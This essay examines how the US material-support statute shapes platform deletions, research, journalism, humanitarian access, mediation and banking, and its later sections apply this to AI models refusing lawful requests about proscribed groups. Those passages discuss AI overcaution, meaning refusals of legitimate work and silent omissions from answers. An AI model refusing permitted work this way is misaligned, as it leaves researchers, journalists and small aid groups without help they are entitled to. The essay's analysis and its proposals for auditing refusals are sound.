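The clearest case so far came in early October 2025, when YouTube deleted the channels of three Palestinian human rights groups that the United States had sanctioned in September for their work with the ICC. The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 lost videos, including an investigation into the killing of the journalist Shireen Abu Akleh. YouTube confirmed that it had acted as a direct result of the sanctions, so there is little need to speculate about whether advertisers influenced the decision. But it had told one of the groups, Al-Haq, only that its content violated YouTube's guidelines. Douek had argued that platforms hide the law's influence by citing their own rules, as YouTube did in this case.

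These were not terrorism sanctions, and Section 2339B played no direct part. The case shows that a major platform will delete a group's lawful videos because of an American listing, but it doesn't show how often the material-support law leads to such deletions. The other recent evidence is less specific. *From Counterterrorism to Content Moderation* (Clio and the Contemporary, 2026) reports that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh documented at least 3,520 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which Meta restricted content related to Palestinian struggles. The total can't show how common such restrictions were, or whether Meta's lawyers, software or commercial interests caused them.

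The law very probably makes platforms more cautious, especially about accounts run by listed groups. There is much less reason to think it causes most of their deletions of lawful posts.

### The reply that platforms removed too little

Many people think the platforms' real failure was leaving propaganda up, and on this view a platform is right to fear the law. In *Terrorist Speech on Social Media*, Tsesis (2017) argues that the doctrines on incitement, threats and material support let the government prosecute dangerous terrorist speech online without violating free expression. Douek quotes a companion article in which Tsesis calls the companies "too often recalcitrant, tardy, or uncooperative" about removing such speech.

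BSR's findings partly support him. Meta had left up praise of Hamas and incitement against Israelis, and had missed even more rule-breaking material in Hebrew. BSR's interviewees said that right-wing Israelis had used WhatsApp to coordinate attacks on Arab and Jewish Israelis. BSR noted that such failures are harder to measure than wrongful removals, so a debate that relies on counts of deleted posts will tend to understate them.

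A platform can leave up incitement and delete news at the same time, as Meta did. Stricter settings on the same software would have caught more incitement but also deleted more news. More reviewers who understood Palestinian Arabic and Hebrew would have reduced both errors, and Meta had too few when its daily caseload rose as much as tenfold. Tsesis's side can still argue that losing some lawful posts is worthwhile if fewer people see recruitment videos. That argument is reasonable for the hundredth copy of an Islamic State film, but not for the only recording of an air strike on a hospital. BSR suggested that Meta store removed material that victims might need later, which would preserve evidence for courts without returning propaganda to public view.

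### Researchers

Researchers have lost access to primary material. The Syrian deletions removed sources that historians and investigators were using. In May 2021, WhatsApp disabled the accounts of some academics while acting against groups that belonged to terrorist organisations. It restored the accounts once it learned of the mistake.

The evidence on interviews consists mostly of researchers' fears. Fazal and Martini (2012), a political scientist and a trade lawyer, warned that under *Humanitarian Law Project* a scholar who buys tea for a member of a listed group might be giving the group material support. Describing the research to the member might also count, if it amounted to advice. They thought a prosecution over the tea "highly unlikely" but saw more danger for scholars whose work reaches policymakers. They cited no case of a prosecuted researcher. Their worry about advice is better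 founded than their worry about tea, since a scholar who answers a group's questions about strategy might give it something useful, which merely asking questions does not.

For *Catch 22* (2025), Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues interviewed 39 people who study extremism and terrorism online. None had been arrested for handling terrorist material, but some were uneasy about having to defend themselves, especially under Britain's broad laws. One had written a master's dissertation on Islamic State propaganda at a British university, where the supervisor set up a shared folder so that the videos would not be on the student's own computer if the police asked. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act makes such precautions understandable, but they are weak evidence of the American statute's effects, because that statute does not punish reading.

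Universities can also obstruct research without a prosecutor's involvement. A senior researcher in North America told Whittaker and colleagues that ethics boards "can tie you up for a good two or three years". Several interviewees thought their institutions cared more about liability and reputation than about researchers' welfare. But only 14 of the 39 interviewees said their projects had gone through ethics review, so too little oversight was at least as common as too much. The interviewees all worked in the field and were found through one another's recommendations, so the sample would miss anyone whom the law had frightened into choosing another subject.

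Police have on rare occasions arrested researchers. In 2008 British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, over an al-Qaeda manual he was using for his research. They held him for several days, released him without charge and later paid him compensation.

### Journalists

There are more documented cases of journalists' work being removed. Meta deleted a post in which Raya FM, a Palestinian radio station, reported that the Qassam Brigades had claimed responsibility for shelling Israeli towns. The Oversight Board's cases on Al Jazeera and the Taliban concerned similar mistakes. WhatsApp also disabled some journalists' accounts in May 2021. Reporters may join a group's channel to read its announcements, and a system that uses only membership data can misclassify them as supporters.

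Journalists still interview members of proscribed groups. After the United States listed the Sinaloa Cartel in February 2025, CNN's Isobel Yeung interviewed a masked member and asked him to respond to President Trump. Mediaite reported a backlash from conservatives, which is less serious than a prosecution. However, a freelance reporter in Sinaloa may not have lawyers, as CNN does. Crosta (2025), in *Mexican Cartels as Foreign Terrorist Organizations*, warned that the listings could affect journalists and human rights groups in areas that cartels control. The warning is plausible, especially where a reporter has to pay for safe passage, but it is a forecast, and Crosta runs an organisation that works on environmental crime.

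Self-censorship is hard to document because people who stay silent rarely leave a record. The British litigation over Palestine Action produced some of the best evidence. In the High Court's *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges considered how far other people would hold back from lawful activities, and gave little weight to those who had openly declared support for the group and been arrested. Verfassungsblog (2026) notes that organisations had told the court they felt inhibited even from campaigning against the ban, in case people took this as support for the group. Amnesty International, one of the affected organisations, says the court also recognised effects on journalists, academics and teaching.

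The High Court and the Court of Appeal, which later upheld the ban, had statements from people who felt pressure not to speak, but no measurement of how much people had stopped saying. These people's fear had a firmer basis than an American columnist's, because British law punishes some opinions even when people express them independently.

### Platform removal and model refusal

AI companies are subject to the same vague statute as the platforms, Section 2339B, and have at least as much reason for caution. This gives them an incentive to have their models refuse even lawful requests, though there is no public evidence comparable to BSR's review that fear of the statute has caused such refusals.

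Current AI models are very different from older moderation software. Jeff Deutch of the Syrian Archive told the Taipei Times (2020) that "AI is notoriously context-blind", which was a fair criticism of the moderation software of the time. A current model can usually tell the Al-Aqsa Mosque from the Al-Aqsa Martyrs' Brigades, and can explain why a rainbow flag behind Hezbollah's leader is satire. It can also give part of an answer, such as explaining a bombing without describing how the bomb worked, whereas a platform usually has to keep or delete the whole post. If such a model refuses a student's question about Hezbollah, the cause is more likely to be overcautious rules or training, which the company can change, than a failure to understand context.

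| | Removed post | Refused request |
|---|---|---|
| What the user loses | The post, and sometimes a whole channel | An answer, which another source may supply |
| Who can notice | The author and the audience | Usually only the user |
| Where the user can appeal | The company, and for Meta sometimes the Oversight Board | Usually nowhere, though the user can rephrase |
| How outsiders can study it | By checking which public posts have disappeared | By sending test requests |

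A refusal does less damage than the loss of a unique video, because it destroys nothing. But the Syrian Archive could count missing videos because they had once been public, and nobody can similarly count the answers a model never wrote. A model can also leave out a relevant quotation without saying so, and the user has no reason to complain about what looks like a full answer.

Outsiders can audit a model more easily than a platform in one respect, because they can ask it the same question a thousand times, in English and in Palestinian Arabic, changing only the name of the group. On Facebook, the same test would require publishing a thousand posts about terrorism. Such tests have limits, because a new test account has no history and the company may add safeguards to its products or change the model a week later. Companies should therefore let independent auditors examine a sample of real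 refusals, with users' identities removed, and should publish refusal rates by language for questions about proscribed groups.

Mistakes can also spread from one company to many. Al Jaloud and colleagues criticised a database that platforms use to share digital fingerprints of supposed terrorist images, because one wrong entry could affect every participating platform. Many products may also run on the same AI model, so a newsroom's translation tool and a university's research assistant could both refuse the same harmless request.

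BSR found that Meta's wrongful removals left "false" strikes on users' accounts, which reduced the reach of their later posts and stayed in place unless the users appealed. A chatbot user who doesn't know that a refusal has counted against the account can't appeal, so an AI company should not treat a refused question as evidence against the person who asked it until someone has read the conversation and found a violation.

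## Effects on humanitarian and peace work

Unlike most journalists, aid agencies often can't choose whether to deal with a proscribed group, because a group that holds a district also controls the road into it. To feed a town under al-Shabaab, a Somali group that the United States has listed as a terrorist organisation since 2008, an agency has to ask local commanders to let its trucks through and may have to pay at their checkpoints. An organisation that wants fighters to stop killing prisoners has to teach them the rules on treating prisoners. A mediator has to bring both sides together, and someone has to pay for the venue.

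Under the Geneva Conventions, an impartial body such as the Red Cross may offer its services to every side in a civil war, including a proscribed group that is a party to it. *Criminalizing Humanitarian Relief* (2012) examined whether the American material-support statutes are compatible with the law of armed conflict. Chatham House (2017) identifies three areas where counterterrorism measures could conflict with that law: the right to offer services, the rules on relief operations, and the protection of the wounded and those who treat them.

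### What Section 2339B reaches

Section 2339B forbids support to the group, but not to people who live under its control. The Charity & Security Network's *Material Support and the Need for NGO Access to Civilians in Need* objects that the law allows giving someone a pill but not the water to swallow it with. That is true when the aid goes to the group, but a well for villagers is not support for al-Shabaab just because the group patrols their village.

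Giving humanitarian aid can lead to a conviction for supporting a proscribed group. The Holy Land Foundation, once the largest Muslim charity in the United States, sent money to local committees that gave out aid in the West Bank and Gaza. Prosecutors accepted that the aid was genuine, and the committees were not on any American list of proscribed groups. But prosecutors argued that Hamas controlled the committees and won support through their work. In 2008 a jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders, two of whom were sentenced to 65 years in prison.

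The exemption for medicine is also narrow, covering medicine itself but not a doctor's services. For that reason, a federal appeals court in 2011 upheld the conviction of Rafiq Sabir, a Florida doctor who had promised an undercover FBI agent that he would treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters.

Asking a listed group's commander to open a road should be lawful, because the Supreme Court's 2010 reading of the statute leaves people free to talk to such a group and the request gives the group nothing. The Charity & Security Network has compiled the government's statements to the Court about which contacts it considers permissible. Officials have sometimes been much stricter. Liz Hume, formerly of the American aid agency USAID, told the development news site Devex that the rule there was "No tea for terrorists", and that she had warned partners not even to speak to the Tamil Tigers.

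### The power to approve help in advance

Under Section 2339B(j) of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of State can approve help in advance only if it is training, expert advice or personnel. The Secretary could therefore approve a course for al-Shabaab on the treatment of prisoners, but not the fighters' hotel rooms or the toll the teachers pay on the way.

According to *Preventing Peace* (Corrado, Guinane and colleagues, 2021), a report by two organisations that want Congress to change the law, the State Department had never used the power for peacebuilding as of July 2021. There is no public sign that it has since. The Charity & Security Network's *Approval of Peacebuilding Activities* contains a draft order for Hillary Clinton to issue as Secretary of State. The order would have approved all three kinds of help if they were meant to reduce violent conflict and furthered only lawful, peaceful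 activities.

Officials' incentives may explain the disuse. An official who approves a workshop will take the blame if the group exploits what it learns, but hardly anyone will notice if a workshop never happens.

### The Somali famine

The clearest accounts of harm come from Somalia, where the UN declared a famine in July 2011. *Somalia in Crisis* (Modirzadeh, Lewis and Gray, 2015) reports that al-Shabaab restricted access to the affected areas, and agencies had to decide whether to pay it a "tax" to get in. Many of the agencies depended on US government money.

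*The Chilling Effect of the "Material Support" Law on Humanitarian Aid* (Adelsberg, Pitts and Shebaya, 2013) found that prosecutors had mostly used the material support statute against people accused of serious terrorism offences, but that aid workers and Muslim donors still had a "palpable fear" of prosecution. According to the Charity & Security Network's summary of the article, nearly two million at-risk people were in territory al-Shabaab controlled. Many agencies worked elsewhere because they feared prosecution if the group took some of their supplies, and the worst-hit regions went largely without international aid.

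About 260,000 people died in the famine, but the statute can explain only part of that toll. There was also a severe drought, and al-Shabaab expelled agencies and threatened their staff. The World Food Programme had pulled out of much of the south in early 2010, citing attacks and demands for payment. In August 2011, after the famine had begun, American officials said they did not intend to prosecute agencies acting in good faith. The fear of prosecution very probably caused deaths, but nobody can separate them from the deaths al-Shabaab caused.

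### Mediation

The evidence on peace work is weaker because it consists mostly of individual cases collected by campaigners. In Sri Lanka, according to Corrado and colleagues, American officials asked Visaka Dharmadasa, who ran a US-funded dialogue between professionals, to certify that no participant sympathised with the Tamil Tigers and that the tea houses she visited had no ties to them. Her organisation closed the project halfway through. The criminal law, Section 2339B, requires no such certification.

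They misstate the law in another of their cases. They write that American-funded trainers in Nepal could not help Maoists who had joined the government because the Maoists were on the FTO list. The Maoists were on the terrorism sanctions list and an immigration list but never on the FTO list, so Section 2339B did not apply to them. A small charity's board can hardly be blamed for confusing the lists when specialists do too.

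The government has taken the problem seriously in at least one case. Corrado and colleagues note that successive administrations kept the Afghan Taliban off the FTO list partly to leave room for negotiations.

### Banks

A charity willing to take the legal risk still needs a bank. Under Section 2339B, a bank that learns it holds money in which a listed group has an interest must freeze and report it. A bank that knowingly fails to do so faces a penalty of $50,000 or twice the amount, whichever is greater. A bank that earns a small fee on each transfer to Somalia has little reason to keep a customer whose payments it must investigate. Dropping or restricting such customers is called de-risking.

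The Charity & Security Network commissioned a survey in 2017 of 305 randomly sampled American nonprofits working abroad. About two-thirds reported trouble with banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, at 37%, while only about 6% had lost an account. When money could not get through in time, 42% carried cash, which is harder to trace. The survey measured trouble with banks in general, so it can't show how much came from Section 2339B and how much from sanctions or anti-money-laundering rules.

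Later evidence is mixed. CSIS's *Safeguarding Humanitarian Action* reports that the Norwegian Refugee Council, a large aid agency, recorded a 40% fall in de-risking after a change in UN rules in December 2022. But that is one agency's experience, and its own June 2025 briefing, Jaeger's *Overcoming derisking of humanitarian payment channels to regions impacted by sanctions*, calls de-risking an increasingly prominent problem and says that transfers often take several months longer than they should, or fail. *Financial access challenges specific to non-profit organisations, notably local and faith-based organisations* (Spencer and Alderson, 2025) singles out the difficulties of local groups, especially women-led and Muslim faith-based ones. Such groups are also the least likely to have a lawyer who can argue with a bank.

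### Resolution 2664 and the Treasury's licences

UN Security Council Resolution 2664 exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in the UN's sanctions. For the al-Qaida and Islamic State list, the exemption was due to expire after two years, but Resolution 2761 made it permanent in December 2024. Neither resolution changes any country's criminal law on terrorism.

The Treasury carried out Resolution 2664 by issuing or amending "general licences", which anyone who meets their terms can use without applying. The changes affected more than 30 sanctions programmes, according to OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023). The licence for nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) covers noncommercial work that directly benefits civilians, including peacebuilding and helping former fighters return to civilian life. It does not allow an NGO to knowingly send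 money to a sanctioned group, except for taxes, fees, permits and utility bills that are ordinary and necessary to the work. OFAC adds that its enforcement does not focus on cases where some aid reaches a group's members in an emergency without the giver's knowledge.

An aid agency that follows the licence can still break Section 2339B, because the licence lifts only sanctions prohibitions. Congress put the Attorney General, not the Treasury, in charge of investigating offences under that section. The Treasury's power to excuse a bank from freezing a group's money does not extend to excusing a charity from the crime. OFAC warns that its licences do not "relieve persons from compliance with any other laws", so a charity could not easily claim that the government had misled it.

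| Activity | Section 2339B | Approval under 2339B(j) | Treasury licence for NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for safe passage | Probably lawful | Not needed | Covered as part of aid work |
| Paying a checkpoint fee | Money to the group, so material support | Unavailable | Covered if ordinary and necessary |
| Teaching fighters the laws of war | Training | Available | Probably covered as peacebuilding |
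| Hosting talks | Rooms, flights and advice probably count | Available for the advice only | Probably covered as peacebuilding |

The checkpoint fee is the clearest example of the gap, because the Treasury allows the payment but the criminal statute forbids it and the Secretary of State cannot approve it. Prosecution over such a fee is very unlikely, since the Treasury and the Justice Department answer to the same President. But prosecutors usually have eight years to bring a charge, and a new administration could take a different view in that time.

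An article in Just Security welcomed the licences but still urged Congress to act, reflecting a decade of lobbying by more than 50 organisations. Corrado and colleagues had proposed protecting peacebuilding and humanitarian groups from prosecution for anything the Treasury licenses, which would close the gap with the fewest additions to the existing system. Adelsberg and colleagues suggested safe harbours based on the kind of aid, the recipient and the donor's intent, preferably in the statute but otherwise in guidance to prosecutors. They also suggested publishing a list of safe charities, which might do harm as well as good because banks could treat any charity left off it as suspect.

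### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The effect of a listing depends heavily on the licences, as the two US listings of the Houthis show. The Treasury issued five licences with the first listing, in January 2021. Corrado and colleagues write that aid and peace work still "ground to a halt" because agencies feared prosecution, a strong claim given that the listing lasted four weeks. When the second listing came in March 2025, general humanitarian licences were already in place, but the Treasury narrowed some of the licences specific to Yemen. It ended permission for telecommunications into or out of the country and, from April, for deliveries of refined petroleum. It also withdrew its guidance on aid to Yemenis. Hospitals in Yemen run generators, so the petroleum rule could affect patients more than any rule about medicine.

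The effect of the Houthis' second listing on aid to Yemen would be hard to measure. The Houthis have detained dozens of UN and aid workers, and the United States closed USAID in 2025. Either could reduce aid by more than fear of Section 2339B does.

International standards became more favourable to charities. In June 2026 the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, added the exemptions in Resolutions 2664 and 2761 to Recommendation 6, its rule on terrorism sanctions (FATF, 2026). Banks pay attention to these standards, but six months is too short to judge the result. The Charity & Security Network's *C&SN Bi-weekly Newsletter* (2026) reported in December that aid organisations were still losing access to banking.

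American politics moved the other way. *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (Shamsi, 2025) describes President Trump's memorandum on political violence as chilling for nonprofits and their donors. In November 2026 the Florida branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, suspended its work after the state listed it as a domestic terrorist organisation. The White House was also considering an order to suspend some nonprofits' tax exemptions by labelling them terrorist, according to press reports cited by the Charity & Security Network. None of this changes Section 2339B, but a charity's directors may reasonably trust prosecutors' restraint less than they did in 2021.

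### The government's case and the charities' reply

The government's strongest point is that armed groups profit from aid by taxing it, stealing it and taking credit for it. UN monitors reported in 2010 that as much as half of the food aid in Somalia was going to contractors, local UN staff and militants, although the World Food Programme disputed the figure. A blanket exemption for anything called humanitarian would encourage armed groups to set up their own charities. It would also weaken an agency's bargaining position at checkpoints, where saying "American law forbids it" may help the agency negotiate a lower payment.

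The government can also point to its restraint. The Charity & Security Network acknowledges that the government has not prosecuted anyone for peacebuilding since the 2010 ruling. When a private party sued the Carter Center, claiming that its peace work was material support, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case.

Charities reply that the fear of prosecution deters them even when nobody is prosecuted, and here they have the better argument. Chesney, who thinks the scope of the 2010 ruling is limited, also recognises the effect of "the mere prospect of prosecution". The Holy Land sentences were long enough to deter charity directors on their own. Charities also risk sanctions and civil claims. ICNL, a legal organisation that works on civil society, counts nine American nonprofits that the government has put on its terrorism sanctions list, and being listed also suspended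 their tax exemption. In 2018 Norwegian People's Aid paid about $2 million to settle claims that it had wrongly certified to USAID that it gave no material support. Its disputed work included clearing mines in Iran and a democracy project for young people in Gaza.

The reply does not answer the concern about diversion, but it suggests that the government could put its existing restraint into law and give up very little. If prosecutors never intend to charge an agency over an ordinary checkpoint fee, exempting that fee would not prevent any prosecutions and would reassure the agencies that now stay away.

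### An aid worker's requests

An AI company is in much the same position as the banks. It earns very little from one aid worker's subscription, and the worker's requests constantly mention listed groups. If the company's rules make the model refuse these requests, small local charities, many of which have already lost their bank, will lose a source of help they can afford.

Suppose an aid worker asks a model for a plan to persuade an al-Shabaab commander to let food trucks into a town. The model should write a good one. Although the agency will be in contact with the group, the plan serves the agency and the people it feeds. It can cover whom to approach first, what the agency can offer (such as advance notice of the route) without handing anything over to the group, and what it should never concede, including the list of recipients and control of the distribution. It should also prepare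 the worker for a demand for money.

At that point, the model should advise the worker to consult a lawyer before anyone pays, and explain that a fee may be material support even if it falls within the Treasury's licence. The model should still provide the plan. If the worker asks how to record the payment as fuel, the model should refuse, since a false entry would deceive the donor and make a lawyer's job much harder. It should also refuse to draft a counter-offer for the commander to use.

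A summary of sanctions rules describes the law, and there is no good reason to refuse it. The larger danger is a confident mistake. A model that learned the Yemen rules from the Treasury's older guidance might tell an agency that it could still import diesel for a hospital. The model should give the date of the rules it relies on, check the current licences if it can search, and state plainly that a Treasury licence does not protect anyone from Section 2339B.

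A good summary would also include details that a cautious bank might miss. OFAC says that an office run by a sanctioned official is not itself under sanctions unless sanctioned people own at least half of it. An agency may therefore be able to pay a district water office whose director is sanctioned. But the Holy Land prosecutors based their argument on control rather than ownership, so the same payment could be treated differently under the criminal statute. Whether to pay a particular office is a question for a lawyer. If an agency doesn't have one, the model should suggest both calling OFAC's hotline about the sanctions rules and asking the donor's compliance staff.

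A leaflet on treating prisoners would tell fighters not to kill, beat or humiliate them, and to feed them, treat the wounded and let the Red Cross visit. Few texts about armed groups are less likely to hurt anyone. But an American who teaches it as a course arranged with al-Shabaab may well commit a crime, because its subject is close to what the Supreme Court said Americans could not teach the PKK.

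The model should write a general leaflet that would suit any army or militia. Anyone may publish such a text, and tailoring it would add almost nothing because the rules on prisoners are the same for everyone. If the worker plans to teach it to a listed group, the model should explain the risk, mention the Secretary of State's power to approve training, and recommend legal advice before the course begins. It should not add the group's emblem, adapt the leaflet to its command structure or answer its commanders' questions about their operations. A Swiss delegate may face less risk than an American one, but the company behind the model is still American, which is a fair reason for the model to provide only the general text.

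A model should refuse to write text that serves a proscribed group, such as a fundraising appeal, rather than write it with a warning to consult a lawyer. That warning is useful when the text serves civilians or prisoners and the legal risk lies in what the user does next. Anthropic's ban on material support has no stated exception for aid work, but one would be easy to add. It could let the model help independent organisations that are trying to reach, protect or treat people under a proscribed group's control, as long as the model does not write for the group or help hide a payment to it.
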